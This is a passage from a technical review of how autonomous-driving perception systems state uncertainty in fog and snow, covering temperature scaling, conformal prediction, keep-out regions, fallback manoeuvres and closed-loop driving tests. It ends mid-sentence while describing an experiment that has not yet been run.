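A network trained on clear scans learns how often a pattern of points is a car in clear air. In heavy snow, the same pattern may be a clump of flakes, but the network still assigns it the clear-air confidence. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A raw score of 4 means 98% confidence, and dividing it by 2 gives 88%. Engineers choose the constant on a calibration set, so a constant chosen on clear days corrects clear-day overconfidence, and the same constant is used for every input, including scans taken in snow.

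Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the leading methods on classification tasks and found that calibration worsened as the test data moved away from the training data. The same happens with lidar. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, measured the calibration of networks that assign every lidar point to a class, such as road or car. These are the calibration errors, in percent, of one network trained on clean scans and tested on artificially damaged ones:

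| Condition | nuScenes | With temperature scaling | SemanticKITTI | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.45 | 2.34 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| Wet ground | 2.63 | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.46 |
| Fog | 5.52 | 5.42 | 12.66 | 12.55 |
| Snow | 13.79 | 13.32 | 7.10 | 6.96 |
| Missing beams | 2.58 | 2.48 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Fog quadruples the calibration error on SemanticKITTI, snow raises it more than fivefold on nuScenes, and temperature scaling barely helps in either case. Since fog is worse on one dataset and snow on the other, engineers could not apply the same fixed correction for fog to every car. Kong and colleagues also found that the networks were less accurate at long range but no less confident, so they made the temperature increase with distance. This lowered the error to 10.94% in fog on SemanticKITTI and 11.31% in snow on nuScenes, still several times the values on clean data.

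Removing whole beams hardly changed the error. This is mildly reassuring for sparse scans, but the test measures error only on the remaining points, so it leaves out any object that has lost all its points.

Kong and colleagues also used a dataset recorded in real bad weather, on which three networks had calibration errors of 5.3 to 5.9%, well below the worst results in simulated snow and fog. But these networks had trained on scans from the same dataset, so we can learn little from this result about how well calibrated a network is in fog when its training data had none.

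For detected objects, the most detailed recent test is by Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*. They trained a lidar detector on nuScenes, corrected its uncertainties on 40% of the validation data and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the test on data with ten simulated corruptions at three levels of severity. The errors are again in percent:

| Lidar detector | Clean data | Corrupted data |
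|---|---|---|
| Confidence, uncorrected | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Confidence, corrected for each class | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Confidence, also adjusted for familiarity | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Position intervals, uncorrected | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Position intervals, corrected for each class | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Position intervals, also adjusted for familiarity | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The correction for the position intervals removed two thirds of the error on clean data but only a sixth on corrupted data. The correction for confidence carried over better to corrupted data. Averaging over classes can mask errors in confidence, since a single correction for all classes left an error of 10.1% on clean data, compared with 2.3% for separate corrections for each class.

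Beemelmanns and colleagues propose a method called "Familiarity", which estimates how closely the internal features of a detected object resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data. If the features are unusual, the method widens the intervals and lowers the confidence. This is the right kind of response to fog, but the adjustment is capped. For the lidar detector, it can change the variance of a position by at most 15%, or the standard deviation by about 7%. If fog doubled the typical error, the intervals would remain far too narrow. A higher cap would allow larger corrections in fog, at the risk of overcorrecting in clear weather.

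### Dropout, ensembles and predicted variance

The same study compares the main ways of producing an uncertainty in the first place. Monte Carlo dropout measures the spread of repeated runs of one network. An ensemble measures the spread between separately trained networks. A network with predicted variance runs once and outputs its own expected squared error. These are the results for the lidar detector on clean data, with miscalibration areas in percent:

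| Method | Position | Size | Orientation | Detection score (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 6 runs | 31.6 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble of 6 | 23.1 | 39.3 | 32.0 | 50.8 |
| Predicted variance | 4.7 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 54.5 |

The worst possible value is 50%, and dropout and ensembles did very badly here, mostly by being overconfident. Using 12 runs or networks instead of 6 brought no overall improvement. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the merging step, where the program has to work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, it lumps neighbouring traffic cones together.

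The comparison also seems to have been unequal from the start. The spread between runs reflects mainly epistemic uncertainty, while predicted variance learns from the actual errors, whatever their cause. Pitropov, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-MIMO*, let every run predict a variance as well. The total is then

σ² = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted values

If three runs put a car at 20, 21 and 22 metres, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1.67, of which the spread between the runs accounts for only 0.67. On clear-weather scans from KITTI, Pitropov and colleagues found dropout, ensembles and their own method about equally well calibrated. Their method obtains several predictions from a single pass and can run twice as fast as the other two. *Invascal* (2026) presents a single-pass method for labelling lidar points, motivated by the same conflict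 between running time and the quality of the uncertainty.

None of these figures comes from corrupted data, so they do not show which method is most reliable in fog. But they add to the earlier doubts about using the spread across dropout runs to judge filled-in lidar points.

### Tests in real fog

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used real images of bad weather, but from cameras rather than lidar or radar. They trained a separate model to estimate the probability that each box from an object detector marks a real object. On new images from its training dataset, the model's calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. On images of real fog from another dataset, boxes with a stated probability of about 9% marked real objects 17% of the time.

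Here fog made the model underconfident, which can also be dangerous. If a planner accepts ten false alarms to avoid one missed object, the best rule is to keep boxes with a probability above 1/11, or 9.1%. In fog, this rule would also discard boxes whose true probability is above 9.1% but whose stated probability is below it.

Radar data often come with no stated uncertainty to test. According to *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026), conventional processing outputs single values for distance, speed and angle. *RaUF* (2026) describes a network that learns an uncertainty for the position of each radar point, using lidar scans as the reference. Lidar is not a reliable reference in fog, when a car depends most on radar, so a test in fog would need surveyed targets or a map instead.

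These studies score the stated uncertainty of measured points, detected boxes and radar targets. An equivalent test for points filled in by a network would be to delete known returns, fill the gaps and count how many true distances fall inside the stated intervals. Deleting returns at random would make the test too easy, so pairs of foggy and clear scans from a fog chamber would be better. The results would have to be reported separately for dark and bright objects, and for near and far ones.

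### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a guarantee. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors:

1. Collect n calibration cases with known true values that the model did not see in training.
2. Compute a score for each, in the simplest case the size of the error.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerated failure rate α and take the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
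5. Add and subtract this score as a margin around every new estimate.

With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres and the network fills a new cell with 20 metres, the interval runs from 19.2 to 20.8 metres.

The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of lying within the margin. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new case in with the calibration cases would not change the probability of any outcome. In practice, the new case has to come from the same conditions as the calibration cases.

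If all 99 cases come from clear days and the new one comes from fog, that condition fails. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and fog makes them three times as large. A margin that contained 95% of the errors in clear air then contains only 49%, and the procedure gives no warning.

Adding foggy cases to the calibration set in their natural proportion restores the guarantee, but only on average. If one case in 20 is foggy, every foggy interval could miss the true value while overall coverage stays at 95%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. For sets of 99 cases, the true coverage varies from set to set around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

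In imputation, the safest unit to count as a case is the drive or the scene, though few datasets contain 99 foggy drives. The 65,536 cells in one range image share the same fog and the same street, so their errors are far from independent. Ten foggy scans from one drive are closer to one case than to 655,360.

A single margin is also too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to predict how large the margin should be. For boxes in camera images, the method divides each calibration error by the predicted margin, ranks the resulting ratios, and multiplies the predicted margins by a ratio chosen by its rank. This cut the average interval width by about half while coverage stayed at roughly 90%.

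Kumar and colleagues also tried adaptive margins in simulated robot navigation, with hidden obstacles, errors in the robot's own position, and a lidar that missed 18.8% of glass surfaces. The robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials and its detours added 4.5% extra distance, compared with 87.8% and 12.2% for a fixed margin.

The same division could fix TULIP's rule for rejecting filled-in lidar points. Conformal prediction would measure how the spread relates to the error for each sensor, but this measurement would still have to be made in fog.

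### Adjusting the margin to the weather

The most direct remedy is a separate calibration for each kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues tested this with a relative of conformal prediction that sets a detector's confidence threshold instead of a margin. If R is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images, their program picks the highest threshold for which

(n · R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

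Each of the repeated random splits used 128 of the 256 foggy photographs for calibration. With α set to 20%, R could therefore be at most 19.4%.

A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit on misses in 98% of the 200 splits. Separate thresholds for each type of weather missed 18.8 to 19.4% of objects in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated at night met the limit only with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which is more than any planner could brake for.

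Calibration cannot recover objects that the detector never proposes. Such objects made up 11 to 18% of the total in these tests, so no threshold could have guaranteed a miss rate of 10%. Calibrating separately for each weather condition requires the car to recognise the condition, and Taylor and colleagues' attempts to identify fog from the camera image failed. Fog also varies in density, and a margin calibrated at a visibility of 200 metres would be too small at 50 metres. Splitting fog into finer categories would require separate calibration data for each, with at least 19 cases for a 95% margin and 99 for a 99% margin.

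Reweighting avoids fixed categories by giving more influence to calibration cases that resemble the current conditions. If 50 of 1,000 cases are foggy, counting each of them 19 times gives fog and clear weather equal influence, but the weighted set then provides only about as much statistical information as 190 equally weighted cases. If no cases are foggy, there is nothing to weight. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Farinhas and colleagues on artificial data with sudden changes, in which weighting lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just within a limit of 20%. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the guarantee for weighted data includes a penalty for the remaining mismatch, which nobody can calculate in practice.

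The margin can also adjust itself while the car drives. After each estimate whose true value becomes known, the program changes the margin by

γ · (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the true value lay outside the interval and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the step size. With γ at 10 centimetres and α at 0.05, a miss widens the margin by 9.5 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 0.5, so the margin settles where one estimate in 20 fails. This needs no foggy calibration data, but it does need the truth soon afterwards. A car can obtain some of it by driving on, since an object that it estimated at 40 metres may give a clear return at 15. The first estimates in a fog bank would still have margins from clear air, and an object that never produces a return never corrects the margin.

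### When the robot's own movement changes the data

A change in how a vehicle drives can break exchangeability between the calibration data and later data, even if the weather stays the same. Suppose engineers record calibration data while a robot drives, then enlarge the obstacles it detects by the resulting margin. The robot will take wider routes and see the obstacles from new angles, where the detector makes errors that the calibration set does not contain.

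Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, solve this by calibrating on whole rooms instead of single views:

1. They create 400 virtual rooms, 8 metres square, with one to five chairs in each.
2. In every room, they run an existing object detector from a fixed set of 2,000 sampled positions.
3. The score of a room is the smallest margin that, added to every side of the predicted boxes, encloses all visible chairs from all of these positions.
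4. They rank the 400 scores and take the margin for the desired level of safety.

The score covers the worst position in the room, so the robot's route doesn't matter. For a safety level of 85%, the margin was 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a version that averaged over positions.

A margin of 0.75 metres would block many passages, so the robot narrows the margin as it moves by treating a spot as occupied only while every view so far has marked it as occupied. The planner stays within the space known to be free. The method guarantees that the robot completes its run without a collision in at least 85% of new rooms. Dixit and colleagues choose a slightly stricter rank than the basic formula gives, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the calibration set they have.

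In 100 new virtual rooms, the robot using Dixit and colleagues' margin never collided, though it reached its goal slightly less often than robots using less cautious methods. With the averaged margin, the robot misclassified part of a chair as free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. When Dixit and colleagues changed the planner's priorities, the misclassification rate rose from 54% to 64% with the averaged margin and from 0% to 2% with their own margin.

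They then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts. It avoided collisions in 90% of them with the margin from the simulation, but hit a chair in half of them with the averaged margin. With only 30 trials, a robot with a true safety rate of 80% would do at least as well as the first result about one time in eight, but the difference between the two methods is much too large to be chance.

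The method needs many calibration rooms. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of the 400 rooms to retrain the detector and kept 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 metres. When they used 300 for retraining and kept only 100 for calibration, it rose to 0.93 metres.

The guarantee is harder to apply to a road than to a room full of chairs, because it assumes that obstacles stand still and that new rooms resemble those used for calibration. Dixit and colleagues count sensor errors as part of the environment, so foggy scenes could in principle be added to the calibration set. But the method works by enlarging the detector's boxes, and in fog the detector often produces no box for an object. The margin would then have to grow until a neighbouring box covered the missed object, and if the detector reported no boxes at all, no margin would be enough.

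*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same worst-case scoring to outdoor maps that label each cell as a person, car, truck, tree or free space. For every cell, the program keeps all labels it cannot rule out, and the robot stays as far away as the most demanding label requires. The program was calibrated on 50 simulated scenes for a success rate of 90%. In 61 new scenes of the same kind, the kept labels included the true one for the whole run 90% of the time. When the number and position of the trees changed and the light switched from midday to dusk or dawn, the figure fell to 80%. The robot still completed 93% of its runs safely, because not all the wrong labels were on its path.

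The guarantee from Sundarsingh and colleagues covers wrong labels but not missing returns. They explicitly assume that a cell within the sensor's range is free space if it has no measurement, an assumption that fails in fog.

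## How planners use the uncertainty, and what closed-loop tests show

A planner can respond to uncertainty by driving more slowly, keeping further away from other road users, or pausing the trip. All of these lengthen the trip, and some add new risks. Only a closed-loop test, in which the system's steering and braking affect what it encounters next, can show whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. In an open-loop test, the car follows a recording whatever the planner proposes, so a late reaction has no consequences.

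### Speed and sight distance

A car needs vt + v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v, where t is the delay before it brakes and b is the deceleration. Setting this equal to the sight distance d and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that sees 40 metres ahead can stop within that distance from about 69 kilometres an hour, and one that sees 20 metres can stop from about 46. Halving the sight distance lowers this speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

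In fog, a planner should base its speed on the darkest object the car may meet, because lidar detects dark objects at shorter distances than light ones. In the earlier example with a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar detects a black car at up to 25 metres and a white one at up to 41. A planner that relies on the 41 metres will drive at 70 kilometres an hour. If the stationary car ahead is black, the automated car will brake too late and hit it at about 50 kilometres an hour.

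The sight distance is itself an estimate. If the software estimates it at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the planner should subtract 1.64 standard deviations and assume about 32 metres, so that the true distance is at least that long 95% of the time. That lowers the speed from 69 to 60 kilometres an hour. Imputed points should not increase the sight distance, just as they should not mark space in a map as clear.

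*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping-distance rule in simulated roadworks. A separate lidar measures the distance to whatever is in the car's path, and the rule sets the speed so that the car can stop with 3 metres to spare while braking at only 2 metres per second squared. The car's top speed is 32 kilometres an hour, so the rule starts to slow it at about 23 metres. The rule uses the fifth percentile of the measured distances rather than the smallest, so a few stray returns do not stop the car. Heavy snow might stop it, because snow made up 28% of the points in the worst scan from Michigan. The rule has no term for uncertainty, and an obstacle that produces no returns would not slow the car.

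### Keep-out regions

To keep its distance from another vehicle, a planner needs to know where that vehicle may be. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, turn the stated uncertainty into an area that the car must not enter:

1. For a given moment in the future, a prediction program describes the other vehicle's position o as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ.
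2. The planner chooses a probability p and draws the ellipse that contains the vehicle's centre with that probability. The ellipse consists of all positions for which (o − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (o − μ) ≤ β, with β = −2 ln(1 − p).
3. It enlarges the ellipse by the size of the two vehicles. If both point the same way, they touch when their centres are less than R₁ apart lengthwise and less than R₂ apart sideways, where R₁ is the sum of their half-lengths and R₂ the sum of their half-widths. Sliding a rectangle with these half-sides over every point of the ellipse covers the whole keep-out region.
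4. The planner accepts only paths on which the centre of its own car stays outside the region.

As long as the other vehicle is inside the ellipse, the two cannot collide, so the chance of avoiding a collision is at least p. To check a position quickly, the program multiplies all coordinates by Σ^(−1/2). This turns the ellipse into a circle of radius √β and the rectangle into a parallelogram, leaving only one distance to calculate.

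If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres in every direction, the ellipse is a circle. For p = 95%, β is 5.99 and the radius is 0.5 × √5.99, or 1.22 metres. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the radius. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are in neighbouring lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the planner must keep the cars' centre lines at least 3.02 metres apart, so its car can pass. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the required distance is 4.25 metres, which is more than the lane spacing, so its car can't pass in the neighbouring lane.

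This region is larger than it needs to be to guarantee the probability p, although Shah and colleagues describe it as the smallest that does. A car at the edge of the region, alongside the other vehicle, is hit only if that vehicle is more than 1.22 metres closer than expected. The chance of that is 0.7%, well below the allowed 5%, for which a margin of 0.82 metres would be enough. However, p applies to only one vehicle at one moment. Each plan has ten time steps, so a 5% risk at each step could add up to as much as 50%.

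An ellipse suits errors that cluster around one position. When the other driver may either turn or go straight on, Shah and colleagues' planner draws a region for each possibility. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, using a diffusion model to generate a set of possible futures for the ten nearest road users. Their planner limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. Suppose a cyclist keeps well clear of the car in 19 of 20 futures and swerves 1.8 metres too close in the other. The average violation is 9 centimetres over all the futures but 90 centimetres over the worst tenth, so the swerve counts for much more under the planner's limit than it would in an overall average.

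Meng and colleagues report that their method was safer, faster and more comfortable than earlier planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests on recorded traffic from Waymo and Argoverse 2. However, the diffusion model takes road users' past positions as given, so it represents uncertainty about what they may do next but not about whether the sensors have missed one. The ellipse has the same limitation, since an undetected pedestrian has no μ or Σ. An imputation method could supply both, with a Σ large enough to reflect how little data it had.

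### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Sometimes no plan is acceptable given the uncertainty, and the car needs a fallback. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the goal of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists the usual steps as slowing down, pulling over to the curb, stopping, and turning on the hazard lights.

Handing over to a person is another option, but the driver needs time to take over and may not see much in the fog either. Assuming the driver takes five seconds, a car at 69 kilometres an hour travels 96 metres before the driver has control, more than twice its sight distance of 40 metres. The car therefore has to slow down before the driver responds.

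Stopping is considered safe on the assumption that less motion means less risk and, as *When Stopping Fails* points out, that other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In fog they may not be able to. A driver approaching from behind at 80 kilometres an hour needs at least 52 metres to stop, which is too far if visibility is 50 metres. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping on the road without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

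Moving the car again after it stops can be just as hard. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers a car that has stopped in its lane because conditions no longer match those it was designed for. Its supervisor may have to choose between leaving it in a dangerous place and moving it with inadequate sensors. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is much less of a problem. The fallback should therefore begin while the sensors can still find the hard shoulder, so the stated uncertainty has to rise early, as the fog thickens.

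### Does better uncertainty improve driving?

Shah and colleagues tested this directly by combining their planner with two prediction programs that share a neural network design. Trajectron++ predicts where other road users will go from their past movements. HAICU also takes in class uncertainty, meaning the detector's probabilities that an object is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The simplest alternative assumed that every road user keeps a constant velocity, with a fixed standard deviation of 14 centimetres.

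Both networks learned from a dataset that includes class probabilities. The closed-loop test used nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded drives, with simulated road users that react to the car. The table gives results for predictions up to 8 seconds ahead. Time to collision is the time until the car would hit something if everyone kept their current velocity. The typical standard deviations in the last row follow from the average entropy the paper reports.

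| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Time to collision | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Progress compared with a human driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Average position error, best of five predictions | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Typical standard deviation | 2.4 m | 0.95 m | 0.14 m |

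HAICU gave the best score although its predicted positions were the least accurate. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of planner, the quality of the predicted distribution matters more than the accuracy of the predicted positions. They measure that quality by the negative log-likelihood, which was 1.95 for HAICU and 3.29 for Trajectron++.

Each score has a standard error of 0.04, so the lead over Trajectron++ is too large to be chance, but the lead over the constant-velocity baseline could be. The times to collision are even less certain, with standard errors of 0.65 seconds for HAICU and 0.75 seconds for the baseline. At a horizon of 3 seconds, the three scores were 0.64, 0.72 and 0.70.

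Class uncertainty is also a doubtful explanation for the result, because the nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, which HAICU was designed to use. HAICU was not better calibrated by the usual measure either, as the calibration errors are practically equal. That measure is of little use here, because it gives almost the same value to a baseline whose predictions are off by several metres despite a stated standard deviation of 14 centimetres.

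The size of the keep-out regions may explain part of the difference. At 95% coverage, a standard deviation of 2.4 metres gives a radius of almost 6 metres, which blocks the neighbouring lanes on both sides. This is consistent with the poor progress with Trajectron++. By comparison, HAICU's typical radius is 2.3 metres. But size cannot explain all of the difference, because when Shah and colleagues divided Trajectron++'s covariances by four, which halves the radius, its score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. In their example scenes, Trajectron++ misses a vehicle's possible right turn, and rescaling the regions cannot correct this because it does not move them.

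They scaled HAICU's covariances in the same way:

| Covariance multiplied by | Score | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2.35 s |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3.19 s |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.83 s |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.04 s |

The planner scored best with the stated covariance scaled to a third. The gain of 0.04 over the unscaled version means little, because it is within the margin of error and the unscaled version itself scored 0.73 here and 0.79 in the main test. The drop to 0.64 with inflated covariance is more convincing. Time to collision did not improve either, so stating more uncertainty does not by itself make driving safer. One possible reason is that large keep-out regions leave no path between them, and the planner swerves or brakes to get out of one and ends up close to another. The keep-out rule also adds caution of its own, as calculated above, so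 shrinking the covariance may partly offset that caution rather than correct the prediction.

In this test, the planner receives the positions of other road users from the dataset, with no weather effects and no missing or displaced readings. The test shows that a planner can be sensitive to the uncertainty it receives, but not what happens when that uncertainty comes from a lidar scan with missing points.

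### Braking when a collision seems likely

Uncertainty can also trigger a single action. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor called RiskMonitor to planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. RiskMonitor uses the planner's internal features and the predicted paths of nearby road users to estimate the probability that the planned path will come within a metre of a road user. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the car brakes to a standstill.

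The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images of real streets and adds a vehicle on a collision course. The planner was UniAD, which drives from camera images. Xiong and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times. For comparison, they also let the car brake whenever UniAD's own predictions showed another road user overlapping the planned path. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

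| Position of the hazard | UniAD | With the overlap rule | With RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, ahead | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a risk estimate can prevent collisions when the car acts on it. But three quarters of the reduction came from the simple overlap rule. UniAD had often predicted the conflict but kept driving.

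Xiong and colleagues also used the spread of UniAD's planned paths under Monte Carlo dropout as a warning signal. In NeuroNCAP, the chance that this spread was higher for a colliding plan than for a safe one was 50%, the same as guessing, compared with 87% for RiskMonitor. Because a network can be confident in a path that leads into another car, the dropout spread that some imputation methods report may not indicate whether something is in the way, and a planner needs that information.

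NeuroNCAP cannot measure the drawbacks of needless braking because all its scenarios are dangerous, so Xiong and colleagues used recorded drives from nuScenes. At one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor warned of only 34 to 54% of the episodes in which the plan came too close to someone, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it warned of 71 to 84%. Passengers would not tolerate false alarms at either rate. Between 11 and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected, and fog would presumably raise that share.

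### Driving with damaged sensors

Several groups have run closed-loop tests with false or missing data. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) bypassed the sensors and falsified the information that reaches the planner. Its simulated car crossed a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times, with errors injected in about half of the runs.

| Error in the planner's input | Odds of a collision, compared with no error |
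|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| A sector 40 to 60 degrees wide is blank | 4.9 times |
| All positions are rotated | 2.5 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| The information arrives late | 1.8 times |

Erasing a vehicle was thus considerably worse than inventing one, which supports the earlier advice that imputed points may add obstacles but should never clear space. How much worse will differ in other scenarios. Here, all the other vehicles were on the crossing road, so a phantom vehicle could not cause a rear-end collision. When the error involved the third crossing vehicle, the odds of a collision fell to a quarter of their normal value, presumably because the car's timing changed.

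Bad weather seems to make some planners drive faster. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) compares the plans that camera-based driving models make from clear and degraded images of the same scenes. In simulated fog, 42 plans led to a collision that the clear-weather plan avoided. About 90% of them covered more distance than the clear-weather plan, on average 4.8 metres more in 5 seconds. In *GSRAIN* (2026), a closed-loop test of UniAD in simulated rain, the car generally drove faster than in clear weather when another vehicle cut in, and collided with it at 8.5 and 12 millimetres of rain an hour. It also braked later for a stationary car. Both results fit the pattern described at the start, in which software treats undetected objects as empty road.

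*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the problem of corrupted lidar data. The team corrupted camera images, lidar scans or both in the CARLA simulator. The lidar faults included a blocked sector, to imitate mud on the sensor, and a fog-like fault that removed returns depending on their distance and added false ones near the sensor.

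During training, the program that damages the data also records how badly each cell is damaged, as a number M between 0 and 1. The network learns to output a variance V for each cell that satisfies

log V = log V₀ + αM

where V₀ is the variance of the same cell in the undamaged scan. With α = 3, a completely destroyed cell gets about 20 times the variance of an intact one. The network then multiplies the cell's features by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned constant, much as UP-Fuse does for cameras. It also shifts weight between the two sensors as a whole, but neither gets less than 15%. The variance therefore measures damage and not error, so the question of calibration does not quite arise.

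The test covered 36 routes, each driven three times per condition. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser, without variance | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

With a damaged lidar, the factor for violations rose from 0.44 to 0.53, so the better score reflects fewer or less serious violations as well as more progress. This factor combines collisions with offences such as running a red light, so it does not measure how many collisions the weighting prevented. Scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, which makes the gain of 8.5 points with a damaged lidar less certain than the gain of 13.7 points with both sensors damaged.

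A blocked sector raised the lidar's average variance 38-fold, while the fog-like loss of returns raised it only sixfold, although the two faults damaged a similar share of the scan. Tao and colleagues' network also outputs an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which a safety controller could use to slow the car, but they did not use it this way in their driving test. The method gives damaged cells less weight but does not fill them in.

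*MaskFuser* (2024) uses imputation to pretrain its driving network, which learns to reconstruct camera and lidar data with 75% of the features removed. With undamaged sensors, it scored 49.1 on the same set of routes, compared with 47.0 for TransFuser, a difference well within the variation between runs. With 25, 50 and 75% of the input masked, it beat earlier methods by 6.6, 1.5 and 1.6 points. Learning to fill gaps may therefore help a little with driving, but the method gives no uncertainty for what it reconstructs.

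Sahu and colleagues tested their system for roadworks in CARLA's clear, foggy and stormy weather, on 211 routes in all:

| System | Clear | Fog | Storm | Collisions, all weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 47 |
| Camera only | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 45 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 | about 244 |

The version with lidar lost 4 to 6 points in fog and storm. That is surprisingly little compared with the losses in fog chambers, probably because the CARLA simulator's weather settings change the camera images but, by default, not the lidar returns. The lidar that controls the speed would then have the same range in fog as on a clear day. The low top speed also helps, because a car at 32 kilometres an hour hardly needs to detect anything beyond 25 metres.

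### Caution against progress

Collision counts mean little without a measure of progress, because a car or robot that stalls hits fewer things. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) reports an example from robot navigation. In conditions unlike those in training, one network had 4.9 collisions per run and another had 11.4, but the first never reached its goal, while the second did so in 58% of runs.

Other scores have the same weakness. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still across eight driving models. They propose a version that measures comfort by distance travelled, which reduces the correlation to 0.06. With the original score, a planner that stops whenever its sensor data are uncertain would get a high comfort score.

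Missing information can also make a planner too cautious. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a driving program learned by trial and error while vehicles ahead of it were sometimes invisible. With no signal of when this was happening, it kept a greater distance on average and drove more slowly even when it could see every vehicle, and it completed only about 70% of those trips. When a vehicle was invisible, the program either hit it or waited until time ran out. An accurate uncertainty estimate should, in principle, let a planner be careful in fog and drive normally outside it.

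*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts both unnecessary hard braking and missed occasions for braking. It tests a method that decides where in the image to run an object detector, and this method did best on both measures. Each version tested had between 2 and 8 preventable collisions in 465 runs, too few to compare. According to the paper, the experiment describes braking behaviour, not safety.

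### The missing experiment

None of these tests compares collisions when corrupted lidar or radar data are imputed with and without a stated uncertainty, and no such test appears to have been published. Tao and colleagues corrupt the lidar and use uncertainty but impute nothing. MaskFuser learns to reconstruct but gives no uncertainty estimate. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) describes a simulated model car that loses 30% of its lidar scans and replaces each lost scan with the previous one. That is the simplest kind of imputation, but it is part of the disturbance rather than a remedy under test. ModalPatch imputes with and without uncertainty, but its scores measure detection rather than driving.

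The experiment would need a simulator in which fog acts on the lidar and radar returns themselves, with dark and distant objects disappearing first. Each version of the system would then drive the same routes with the same traffic:

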